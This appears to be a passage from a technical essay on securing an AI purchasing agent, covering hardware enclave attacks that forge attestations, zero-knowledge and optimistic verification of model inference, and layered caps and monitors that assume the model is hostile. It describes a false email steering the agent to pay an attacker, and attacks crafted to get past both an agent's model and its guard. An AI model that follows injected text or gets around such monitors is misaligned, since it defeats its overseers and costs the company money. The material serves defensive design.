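This encryption is deterministic, so encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always gives the same ciphertext $C$.

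Somebody who can watch the wires between processor and memory can exploit this without knowing $K$. Suppose the monitor always writes its verdict, "allow" or "refuse", to the same address. An observer who has seen one payment go through and another fail knows both ciphertexts and can read every later verdict.

An attacker who can also change the memory can put old data back. Suppose the monitor stores a total of 0 euros in the morning, and by noon it has allowed 2,000 euros and stored the new total. If the attacker restores the morning's ciphertext, it decrypts correctly, because nothing in it depends on when the chip wrote it. The monitor then reads 0 and allows another 2,000 euros. Its code and measurement have not changed, and the earlier proof of the cap fails only because it assumes that nothing but the monitor changes $s$.

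Intel's older enclaves, on PCs, encrypted data with a value that changed on every write, so repeated data looked different each time. They could protect only 512 megabytes, and server customers wanted to protect up to a terabyte. To allow this, Intel dropped the changing value and the protection against replaying old data that came with it. Sakurai identifies the resulting determinism, meaning that repeated data looks the same each time, as a major cause of both attacks.

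### What Battering RAM and TEE.fail extracted

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In Battering RAM, the board behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, after which the board silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that, on systems with older DDR4 memory, the attack affects both Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines.

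KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the board costs less than 50 euros and that an attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. The new attack bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued for an earlier attack by the same team. Intel accepts that the attackers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will and use this against attestation keys.

The *TEE.fail* attack only observes memory traffic, but it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker has to attach the interposer and control the machine's operating system, and an operator who owns the server can do both. The Ritual essay estimates that this takes about 15 minutes.

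The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, on which both SGX and TDX attestations depend, from an Intel server. While Intel's own enclave was signing with this key, they could tell from repeated ciphertexts which values the enclave was reading from memory, and a single signature gave them enough information to reconstruct the key. The server had every available update, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate", the highest status. According to the essay, the researchers then signed an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at that status.

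AMD's newest server chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. It stops software from reading the ciphertext, but not someone monitoring the wires, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that way from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

The attack also undermines Nvidia's confidential computing, which matters for AI because large models run on graphics processors. Nvidia's chips can protect data in their own memory and sign their own attestations, but they need a protected processor next to them, and a verifier relies on that processor's attestation to link the two. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel attestation, they passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without stealing any key from Nvidia. Verification succeeded even though their language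 model chat program ran with no enclave protection. A company that sells private access to an AI model could use the same trick to read its customers' prompts.

Intel and AMD both replied that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects three recent generations of its server processors but does not change Intel's position. Intel has told the researchers that no update can change the encryption built into existing chips. Some newer Intel processors have an optional integrity check that helps against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM, but it would not stop TEE.fail, which does not alter memory.

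The chip makers' position is consistent, since Intel had published the limits of this encryption in 2021. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use enclaves so that customers don't have to trust the operator, who is best placed to attach an interposer. One of their targets was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and relies on TDX to stop its operators from cheating. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected. Users of such a service need protection from operators with physical access to the hardware, which the chip maker never promised.

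### A stolen key can vouch for anything

If an attacker reads a company's customer records out of one enclave, the loss is serious but limited to what that enclave held. Stealing an attestation key does more damage, because the attacker can use it to certify software that never ran in an enclave.

Suppose the purchasing company has such a key. It uses an ordinary laptop to run a monitor that has no cap. When the lender asks for a fresh attestation, the company writes the published measurement $m_f$ into the document, fills in the rest correctly and signs it. The document then passes every check the lender can make. The lender can reliably infer the software from the signature only if nobody but the chip can sign.

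A forger with the key can also read secrets that clients send later. Clients often encrypt data with a public key that an attestation ties to a trusted program. The forger can create a key pair on the laptop and attest the public half, so even clients who check the attestation before sending their data will encrypt it in a form the forger can decrypt.

If the lender accepts attestations from any genuine Intel server, the company can forge one without getting into a guarded data centre. It can buy a server, take it apart and use its key to sign attestations for a program running anywhere. The lender then relies on the physical security of every such server in the world, including those owned by people who want to cheat it.

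A single leaked secret can be just as bad if many machines share it. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its smart contract data private, gives every validator's enclave the same master key. Chuang and colleagues got the key by attacking one node's enclave directly, without using the stolen attestation key. The more operators there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do the same. Better protection for the attestation key would not reduce this risk.

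### The Milan keys

AMD and Intel can call an interposer attack out of scope because it requires physical access to the machine. That reason does not apply to the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which Shen and Qin (2026) carried out with software alone on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the third generation of EPYC server chips and the first with SEV-SNP.

An attestation from such a chip includes the version of its firmware, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the latest security fixes. This is useful only if old, vulnerable firmware cannot pass itself off as new. AMD therefore gives each version a different signing key. In simplified form, let $s$ be a secret seed that AMD burns into the chip's fuses, and let $H$ be a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Firmware with the version number $v$, from 0 to 255, gets the key material

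$$k_v = H^{\,255-v}(s),$$

which means that the chip applies $H$ to the seed $255-v$ times. Since $k_{v-1} = H(k_v)$, each version can compute the material of all older versions but not of any newer one. An attacker who takes over version 3 can sign as version 3 or lower. If the lender insists on version 4, the attacker has nothing to show.

Anyone who has the seed $s$ can compute every $k_v$, including those for versions that AMD has yet to release. Shen and Qin extracted $s$ by exploiting two faults. The first is a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the chip's security processor, which let them run their own code there by way of old firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021, without technical details, but nobody can change the start-up code after the chip leaves the factory. The second is that AMD had blocked software from reading the seed but had not properly blocked it from writing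 to the fuses that hold the seed, and the researchers used this to work out the seed.

The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which server owners can usually do through a remote management interface. A customer who only rents a virtual machine has neither. The cloud company has both, and so might an intruder in its management network or a company that owns its own server. SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out attackers with this level of access.

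A Milan machine's claim to be up to date is therefore no longer good evidence. AMD can normally respond to a leaked key by releasing new firmware, which gets a new key that the thief cannot compute, but a thief who has the seed can compute the new key too. An attestation from a chip with a stolen seed also looks exactly like one from an intact chip, so the lender's cautious choice is to refuse all Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not show that the attack works on later generations.

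AMD published a security brief about the flaw in the start-up code in May 2026. It told the researchers that one of its experts saw no need to act on the seed, because an attacker must first exploit the start-up flaw, which stems from one AMD had already disclosed. This is a poor answer, because AMD introduced separate keys for each version to protect against attackers who take over old firmware, and Shen and Qin started from old firmware and defeated that protection.

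### Evidence of where the machine is

Most responses to the physical attacks try to show that a machine is somewhere nobody can attach an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signature, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Many servers have this security component, which is separate from the enclave hardware and signs a record of the software the machine started with. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres, or the virtual TPMs it provides to customers. The protected virtual machine collects both an enclave attestation and a TPM record, and the verifier checks that they describe the same start-up. This check is meant to stop someone from cheating by combining an attestation from a server in the office with a TPM record from the cloud.

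The researchers built the design on Google's cloud with Intel processors. It does not yet work with AMD's, whose attestations contain too few of the measurements that have to match. The design also makes the data centre, in the paper's words, a "mutually trusted third party". If the data centre's staff attach an interposer, both signatures will still be valid.

A separate alliance of blockchain projects, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a register linking individual chips to locations. Sakurai reports that adding an entry requires a majority vote of the alliance's members. According to the Ritual essay, only the simplest tier, in which people go and look at the machine, was operating when the essay was written. A lender who uses the register trusts the witnesses and the alliance. The lender also trusts the data centre, because witnesses cannot vouch for what happens to a server after their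 visit.

In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors that includes the chip's unique number. The verifier checks the attestation in the usual way, then checks that the chip number in it appears in a certificate from an organisation the verifier trusts. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests, and a working version covers Intel and AMD chips as well as Arm's planned enclaves. TEE Anchor also stops some forgeries with stolen keys, because the chip maker's certificate connects each key to the chip it came from. A key stolen from a server in the company's office therefore cannot produce an attestation with the number of a chip in the cloud.

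Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud companies. All of these schemes add a party that the lender must trust, and to which it is therefore vulnerable in the sense Szabo reports. With an endorsement, the lender assumes that a named organisation is telling the truth about its machines and guards them well, whereas previously it had to assume that nobody would tamper with the machine, wherever it was. Sakurai says that the scheme relies on the organisation's physical security and does not cover attackers who can get at its machines. This is still an improvement, because the lender can judge a known organisation and the chip maker's signature must still be valid.

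An endorsement is also useless if it comes from the party under suspicion. The purchasing company could issue its own certificates to endorse the server in its office, but the lender should ignore them. If the purchasing company wants to keep its customer records from the cloud company, the cloud company's certificate that the machine is in the cloud company's building does not protect those records.

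Evidence of the chip's location would not have stopped the attack on Milan either. Someone who controls the host's software and firmware can extract the seed from a chip even in a well-guarded building, and the chip's number will still match its certificate.

### Revoking keys and replacing chips

Once someone discovers that a key has leaked, the chip maker can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers who check the revocation list will reject it. Sakurai warns that this can take time, since the victim has to report the theft and the maker has to act on the report. An organisation that endorses its own machines can withdraw an endorsement at once. On Intel servers, the owner can also reset the machine to give it a new identity, which endorsements of the old identity don't cover.

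Revocation is possible only after someone discovers the theft, and a thief who forges only plausible attestations may never give anyone a reason to look. It also can't protect data that clients have already sent. Each revocation covers only one chip, so a cheat who can afford another server can start again.

Many services have stopped accepting every machine with a valid attestation. According to the Ritual essay, each blockchain network that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Chuang and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which users accept only particular processors they know are in secure places. The lender could do this easily, because it needs only one monitor to be genuine.

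Only new hardware would remove the cause. Memory would need encryption that makes repeated data look different every time and works at the scale of a large server. Chuang and colleagues say this needs more research, and Sakurai thinks waiting for it is unrealistic. For faults like those in Milan, Shen and Qin recommend that designers protect the fuses against writing and audit the permanent start-up code much more carefully. AMD cannot make these changes to chips it has already sold.

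The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build enclaves to an open design that outsiders can inspect. In one of its projects, the chip does not store its signing key but regenerates it from tiny irregularities in its silicon, which probing would tend to destroy. That project alone is due to take four years, and according to the essay the complete chip still needs a feasibility study. Until such chips exist, a lender who relies on attestation must trust Intel or AMD, as well as whoever has physical access to the server.

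## Can a mathematical proof replace the trusted chip?

Cryptography lets people check a computation without trusting a chip maker or anyone with physical access to the server. The operator runs the model on any machine and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the output. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone can check it within seconds on an ordinary computer, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model.

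### What the proof establishes

In the usual arrangement, which Gong, Liu and Li, in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe, the provider publishes the model's architecture $A$ and a commitment $c$. The commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes the model's secret weights $W$, the numbers it learned in training. For each input $x$, the provider returns an output $y$ and a proof. The verifier accepts if the proof establishes that

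$$\exists W: \quad \mathrm{Com}(W) = c \;\wedge\; A_W(x) = y.$$

In words: some weights match the commitment, and the architecture with those weights turns $x$ into $y$.

The user still has to know which model the commitment $c$ belongs to. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier checks the commitment against the announced model. Anyone can compute $c$ if the weights are public. If they are secret, the proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to, and Gong and colleagues show that a nominally large model with such weights may take as little compute to run as a small one.

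A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so a provider could also run it repeatedly until it produced a $y$ the provider wanted, then prove only that run. To prevent this, the provider has to commit to the random seed in advance.

### From a network to equations

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work.

1. *Commitment.* The prover computes the fingerprint of the weights, usually once per model. It can't change the weights afterwards, but it can prove facts about them.
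2. *Translation.* Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, so the prover rounds the model's numbers to integers. Matrix multiplications become sums of products. Functions that are awkward to write this way become look-ups in a fixed table.
3. *Proving.* The prover runs the model in this arithmetic, commits to the intermediate values and shows that they satisfy all the equations.
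4. *Checking.* The verifier tests the proof against $A$, $c$, $x$ and $y$.

The verifier avoids repeating the multiplications by using a method called sumcheck. Suppose the prover claims that

$$v = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^n} g(b_1,\dots,b_n),$$

where $g$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in each variable. The prover sends the polynomial $g_1(X)$ that results from summing over every variable except the first. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=v$ and picks a random number $r_1$. The prover must now show that the remaining sum, with $r_1$ in place of $b_1$, equals $g_1(r_1)$. After $n$ rounds, the verifier has to check only a single value of $g$, which the commitments make possible.

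If $v$ is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most $d/p$. An entry in a product of matrices 4,096 wide is a sum of $2^{12}$ products, so checking it takes 12 rounds with $d=2$. With $p$ around $2^{255}$, a false entry passes with probability below $10^{-75}$.

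In practice, the prover derives the random numbers from a hash of the statement. The prover and verifier then don't need to exchange messages, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

### What takes the chip maker's place

The lender now relies on mathematical assumptions, for instance that nobody can solve certain problems about elliptic curves or find two inputs with the same hash. Some proof systems also need a setup ceremony whose participants must destroy a secret, since anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Others, including the Halo2 system used in *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), don't need this ceremony. No server contains a signing key that a thief could use to vouch for software that never ran.

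The proof software must also be correct. Xia and colleagues altered the weights in a refactored public version of the prover zkLLM, and the proofs still passed because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim. The trusted computing base therefore includes the checking program and the translation into equations.

An enclave is also meant to keep data from the machine's owner, which a proof can't do. A proof hides the weights from the verifier, but whoever computes it has to see everything. If the cloud company ran the purchasing agent's model and proved each output, it could still read the customer records.

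### What it costs to prove a model's output

The figures below come from the systems' developers. They are not strictly comparable, because the hardware, rounding and text lengths differ.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 0.39 s (reading a prompt) | Not given for this model |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.34 s | 1 to 3.7 s |
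| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 0.70 s | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.40 s | 0.42 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s | 0.16 to 0.65 s |

zkLLM needs 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. A model that writes an answer makes a new pass for every token, and *DiFR* (2025) passes on an estimate that proving 2,000 of them one by one would take 18 days. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, avoid this by proving the finished text as a whole. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, do the same for an agent's entire transcript, including its tool calls. They proved one run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28.

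An agent that pays a few invoices a day could wait a hundred seconds. The difficulty is model size, since GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is too small to do the purchasing agent's job. With the small Gemma model, Xia and colleagues measured DeepProve at 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 its developers published. But a prompt of 1,024 tokens used up to 260 gigabytes of main memory, and a model with 7 billion parameters failed in every configuration they tried.

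Estimates of proving times for larger models vary widely. Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds for a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in zkLLM, 249 times as long as running the layer normally. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model of the same size and 2.36 seconds to check it.

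The last row of the table would be a great advance if it is right, but it is Attestable's claim about its own product. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable calls its results "alpha", doesn't name its proof system and has released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) classifies even DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary serving.

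### Proving the rule instead of the model

The lender doesn't need to know which model proposed a payment, only that the payment obeyed the cap. That is a much smaller statement. Let $s$ be the total already paid today and $a$ the new amount, both in cents. In arithmetic modulo $p$, minus 1 is the same as $p-1$, so the prover can't simply state that $200{,}000-s-a$ is not negative. It shows instead that the number fits into 18 binary digits:

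$$200{,}000 - s - a = \sum_{i=0}^{17} 2^i b_i, \qquad b_i(b_i-1)=0 \text{ for each } i.$$

That makes 19 equations, and another 19 establish that $a$ is positive. Linking $s$ to a commitment to the day's total adds between a few hundred and tens of thousands of equations, depending on the hash function. One pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens involves about $10^{13}$ multiplications, according to Xia and colleagues, so the rule is hundreds of millions of times smaller.

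*The Aegis Protocol* translates policies in this way. In one example, an agent proves that its clearance is between 1 and 4 and at least as high as the classification of the data it is trying to log.

If the bank pays only when it receives a valid proof, the cap holds even if the model is hostile, because the model supplies only the number $a$. The proof must also be specific to this payment, or the company could reuse an old one. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) therefore proposes tying each proof to the agent, the request, its context and the policy.

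The company could still start from a false total. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges a "committed-value assumption" of this kind, in which the proof is about the committed figures, whether or not they are true. The bank or a smart contract would have to store the latest commitment and require the next proof to start from it.

The program that applies the rule can also be wrong. A draft Ethereum standard, *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* (2026), warns that if a rule interpreter always returned "ALLOW" regardless of its rules, its proofs would still verify.

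If the bank is allowed to see the figures, it can check a rule this simple by adding them up. A proof is worth the effort when the company wants to hide something from the bank or the public, such as its supplier list or total spending.

### Accepting results unless somebody objects

Re-running a whole model's computation to check it also takes much less computing power than proving it. In *optimistic* schemes, a result stands unless somebody re-runs the computation and objects in time. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scheme for models with public weights.

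The provider posts the output, a hash that covers the model, input and output, and a deposit. If a challenger re-runs the model and gets a different result, the provider splits the computation into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger picks the first part where the two disagree, and the provider splits that part again. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, three rounds leave a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee can then settle the dispute with little computation because, as *Game of Coding* (2026) explains, both sides agree on everything before that point.

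When nobody objects, the provider does little extra work. Yao and colleagues measured 0.3 percent more delay on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. But the guarantee depends on three things that a proof does not.

Catching cheating by rerunning the model requires an honest checker with enough computing power and permission to see the inputs. For the purchasing agent, those inputs include the customer records. If providers rarely cheat, a checker paid only for catching them earns almost nothing and may stop checking, which would let providers cheat without being caught.

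It also needs a waiting period. An invoice due in 30 days can wait a week for objections, but the bank must hold the money until that week ends, because a successful objection doesn't recover money already sent.

Finally, honest re-runs have to give the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 1)$ gives 0. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the chip, the software and how many requests they handle together.

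Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this variation is mostly predictable. If the provider records the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how it split the model between chips and how many requests ran together, a re-run matches the original to the last bit. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also reproduced a full pass of a 4-billion-parameter model in software on an ordinary processor, so a checker may not need the provider's hardware.

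*EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software versions and compares outputs byte by byte. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, and reports identical results on CPU and GPU. Yao and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. When they set limits on those differences based on worst-case rounding, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B got through. Tighter limits based on measured differences between chips stopped every attack, but a committee with an honest majority has to apply them.

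### Checking 5 percent

A checker who can't re-run every output can re-run a random sample. If the checker re-runs each output with probability $q=0.05$ and 60 outputs are false, the chance of catching at least one is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95 percent. The operator must commit to its outputs before the checker draws the sample, since otherwise it could falsify only the outputs that won't be checked.

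Sampling is good at exposing an operator who cheats routinely, for example by running a cheaper model than customers pay for, but it is poor at stopping any particular false output. On average, 57 of the 60 get through, and a single one escapes 95 percent of the time. The penalty is what protects the lender, though it might not deter an operator about to go bankrupt. If a false output gains the operator $G$ and discovery costs it $L$, cheating once is unprofitable as long as $(1-q)G < qL$. When $q$ is 5 percent, $L$ must exceed $19G$, so the operator would have to put down more than 38,000 euros to make one false payment of 2,000 unprofitable.

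### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines all these methods. An enclave runs the model and signs its output, which the user can accept provisionally after about half a second. Outsiders, whom the paper calls fishermen, can then re-run the model and dispute the result. A smart contract also requires a zero-knowledge proof at random, about 1 percent of the time. If someone steals the enclave's key, the fishermen and the random proof checks should still expose forged results.

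The combination is sensible, but it protects less than it appears to. Anyone who acts on the provisional result relies on the chip alone. A fisherman needs the question to re-run the model, but the user encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it. The contract also draws only some batches for checking, and checks one output from each. With 100 outputs in a batch, each output has a 0.01 percent chance of being checked.

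All the performance figures come from simulation. Chan and colleagues report an average delay of 0.8 seconds when 1 percent of results are proved, compared with more than 1,200 seconds when every result from a 7-billion-parameter model is proved. These figures are inconsistent, because proving 1 percent of results at that speed would add at least 12 seconds to the average delay. The claimed 1,400-fold speed-up therefore deserves little weight.

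### A valid proof of a wrong payment

The false email about supplier 17's new bank account gets past a proof just as it got past an attestation. The committed model did write the payment after reading the email, so the proof is valid. A checker who re-runs the model will see it write the same payment and find no error.

zkAgent covers more of the chain than most systems, because it also proves where each tool result came from. A provider can't invent an email and blame the mail server. But the attacker's email really did arrive through the mail server. The lender could verify every step from its delivery to the payment call, and the money would still go to the attacker unless a rule about recipients blocked it.

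## How should a designer divide requirements among these guarantees?

No single mechanism covers all six of the purchasing agent's requirements. A supplier list, for example, would block the payment to the attacker's account, but it wouldn't let the lender check which software is running. The designer therefore has to choose a mechanism for each requirement, which takes five steps.

1. Write the requirement as a property that somebody could check, and note who relies on it.
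2. Apply the hostile-model test. Could any sequence of model outputs break the property?
3. Ask the same about the operator, the cloud company, the chip maker and the policy's author, one at a time.
4. Discard every mechanism that could be defeated by someone the relying party distrusts. From the rest, choose the one with the fewest assumptions that the relying party can accept.
5. Suppose one of those assumptions is false after all, and limit the damage.

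### Turning wishes into properties

A program can't enforce "don't overspend" until the designer restates it as a condition the program can compute, such as "on each calendar day in the company's time zone, payments from the account total at most 2,000 euros". Similarly, the supplier rule becomes "every payment goes to one of the 40 accounts on the list that the finance director approved".

For customer records, the designer uses the stricter rule that no outgoing email, payment reference, web address or other text carries the secret label, which a monitor can enforce. The designer also replaces "The cloud company cannot see the data" with "on rented machines, unencrypted customer records exist only inside an enclave".

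Baracaldo places such rules on two scales, one from precise to fuzzy definitions and the other from hard enforcement, which is deterministic, to soft enforcement, which relies on a model. Ordinary code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but "prevent hateful speech" needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo accepts the classifier because nothing better exists for the fuzzy rule. It is a mistake to enforce a precise rule softly, for example by writing the payment cap into the prompt.

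A fuzzy requirement often contains a precise one. For example, "pay only genuine invoices" includes a rule that code can check: pay only if an order and a delivery record match the invoice and nobody has paid for that order before. This check leaves open whether the records are true and what to do about an honest invoice that doesn't match.

The right guarantee for each property also depends on who relies on it. The company wants all six properties, but the lender cares mainly about the cap, the supplier list and the verification of the software, and the customers care about their records. A monitor that the company can switch off may be good enough for the company but useless to the lender.

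### The six requirements

The table applies the procedure to one possible design. A smart contract account holds the 50,000 euros and enforces the cap and the supplier list. Neither the company nor the lender can change its rules alone. The model and a monitor run in enclaves on rented machines, and the monitor holds the key that signs payments. "Yes" means the party could break the requirement alone, even if everything in the last column works.

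| Requirement | Mechanism | Model | Company | Cloud company | Chip maker | Must also work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 2,000 euros a day | Running total in the contract | No | No | No | No | Contract code, validators, token issuer |
| 2. Only the 40 suppliers | Address list in the contract | No | No | No | No | Contract code, validators, the check of the 40 addresses |
| 3. No customer records leave | Secrecy labels on every outgoing call | Partly, through its choice of actions | Yes | Yes, by attacking the hardware | Yes | Monitor, labels, a complete list of exits |
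| 4. Only genuine invoices | Match with order and delivery; a clerk judges exceptions | Partly, by misleading the clerk | Yes, with false records | Yes, by attacking the hardware | Yes | Monitor, the systems that store orders and deliveries |
| 5. Outsiders can verify the software | Remote attestation | No | No, if it cannot touch the machine | Yes, by attacking the hardware | Yes | Reproducible build, expert review |
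| 6. The cloud company cannot see the data | Enclaves for the monitor and the model | Partly, through its choice of actions | Yes | Yes, by attacking the hardware | Yes | Enclave firmware, encrypted connections |

The table has no column for the policy's author because every guarantee depends on the author. An author who types 20,000 instead of 2,000, or publishes the measurement of the wrong program, breaks the guarantee even if every mechanism works. A second person should check the few numbers and names that the guarantees depend on.

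Requirement 6 still relies on the cloud company, which it is meant to exclude, because that company has the machine. If the purchasing company can't accept that, it can keep the records on its own servers, where the cloud company can't read them, and send the rented machine only order numbers.

Requirement 4 needs judgement whatever mechanism the designer chooses. A supplier may deliver 90 of 100 boxes, or add a freight charge that nobody ordered. The matching rule stops such invoices, and a model or a clerk then has to decide what to pay. The supplier can write the invoice to persuade a model, while a clerk's decision depends on the clerk's honesty and attention. The designer can still ensure that neither can override the cap or the supplier list, so that wrong decisions cost at most 2,000 euros a day.

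Payment records can't prove that a service was delivered either. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps as Study Finds Base Payments Cannot Verify* (2026) describes a study that counted about 137 million settlements on the Base blockchain, worth $44 million in total and averaging about 32 cents each. The study found that these totals alone are little evidence of delivery.

### How much an attacker could take

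How much the cap helps depends on where it is and who is attacking. The next table compares four designs, assuming the attacker takes as much as possible. "2,000 a day" means 2,000 euros for each calendar day the attacker has access.

| Design | Only the model is hostile | An administrator at the company is hostile | Someone has broken the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only in the model's instructions | 50,000 | 50,000 | No enclave |
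| Cap in the company's database, where a monitor checks it | 2,000 a day | 50,000 | No enclave |
| Signing key in an enclave whose code checks the cap, with no cap outside | 2,000 a day | 2,000 a day, or 50,000 if the administrator can reset the total | 50,000 |
| Cap and supplier list in a contract that nobody can upgrade | 2,000 a day, to listed suppliers | 2,000 a day, to listed suppliers | 2,000 a day, to listed suppliers |

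The third design depends on the cap check inside the enclave. Without it, a hostile model alone could take all 50,000 euros.

Where the cap survives, the worst loss is

$$L = \min(50{,}000,\; 2{,}000 \cdot D),$$

where $D$ is the number of calendar days touched before somebody revokes the agent's access. Suppose an attack begins at 23:50 on Friday and the company notices at 9:00 on Monday. Only 57 hours have passed, but the attack has touched four days, so the loss can reach 8,000 euros. A rolling 24-hour cap would have limited it to 6,000. After 25 days all four designs can lose the same amount, so a cap is worth little unless somebody looks at the account and can stop the payments.

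If nobody can change the contract and the lender cancels the only key that can make payments, the remaining money will be stuck there forever unless the contract includes a way to return it. The contract must return the money only to a fixed address, such as the lender's, because otherwise a thief could use this feature to avoid the cap. If nobody can upgrade the contract, the company and the lender would also have to set up a new contract to add a forty-first supplier.

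The figures in the table do not include the customer records. If a hostile model finds a way to send the records out, it can do so in a minute, and a limit on payments does not prevent this.

### An attested monitor behind an independent cap

The contract limits the loss, but it can't match invoices with the company's private records. A monitor has to do that, and the design needs an enclave to give the lender evidence that the company is really running the monitor.

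1. The monitor starts in an enclave and creates its signing key there. The hardware signs a document that contains the public half of the key and the monitor's measurement.
2. The lender checks the document against the published code. The company and the lender then authorise that key in the contract.
3. For each payment, the monitor compares the invoice with the order and the delivery, checks the day's total and signs.
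4. The contract checks the signature, the supplier and its own record of the day's total, and pays.

As long as the enclave is sound, the lender knows that every payment has passed the invoice check. If someone extracts the key with one of the hardware attacks described earlier, the lender loses that assurance, but the thief can still send only 2,000 euros a day, and only to listed suppliers. If the contract has a bug that allows larger payments, the monitor still won't sign them. An attacker needs to defeat both the enclave and the contract to take the whole 50,000 euros at once.

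Attestation can also help the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions a hardware root of trust, which verifies that a computer is loading the correct operating system, as a protection for the trusted computing base. The company can likewise refuse to authorise any key whose attestation document has the wrong measurement. Then, if an intruder alters the monitor's code before it starts, the contract will not accept the altered monitor's signatures.

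### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards are worth much less if the same event can defeat both. Suppose each fails with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the failures. The probability that both fail is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

In the earlier example of two barriers that each fail 5 percent of the time, a correlation $\rho$ of only 0.2 raises the chance of both failing from 0.25 to 1.2 percent. Nobody can measure $\rho$ for a system that has never failed, so the designer has to look directly for shared causes of failure.

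The purchasing agent's safeguards could fail together in several ways. If the contract and the monitor get supplier addresses from the same file, a clerk who enters a fraudster's address corrupts both lists. A programmer who confuses euros with cents may make the same mistake in both the contract and the monitor. If the company's administrator also holds the lender's key, one person can satisfy the rule that both the company and the lender must sign.

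When several guarantees fail together, the shared cause is often a model. Baracaldo compares a language model to a doughnut, because training can make the hole smaller but no known method closes it. Even with a smaller hole, the model is only one layer of defence, so Baracaldo warns against using the same model to guard itself. Even two different models may not fail independently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which researchers optimised one attack for the agent's model and another for its guard, and the two attacks together got past both.

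### Delays, approvals and the price of strictness

The designer can accept weaker guarantees against mistakes that are easy to undo. If the agent drafts a bad email, the clerk can delete it before anyone sends it. A blockchain payment is extremely hard to undo. Algithami contrasts it with an ordinary web request, where an error usually leads to nothing worse than wrong information.

A delay can make a payment reversible. Most invoices are due in 30 days, so the contract could hold each payment until the next evening and let the clerk cancel it. If the clerk reviews the queue every afternoon and recognises the false payments, no money is lost, whereas the cap can only limit the loss. A leaked customer record can't be recalled, so the strictest rules should apply to customer records.

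Approval requests need a fixed limit, as the simulations of tired reviewers showed. The company might allow three requests a day and refuse the rest automatically. A hostile model could then use up all three and block a genuine request. That would cause the company some inconvenience, but a hostile model could also cause delays by doing nothing.

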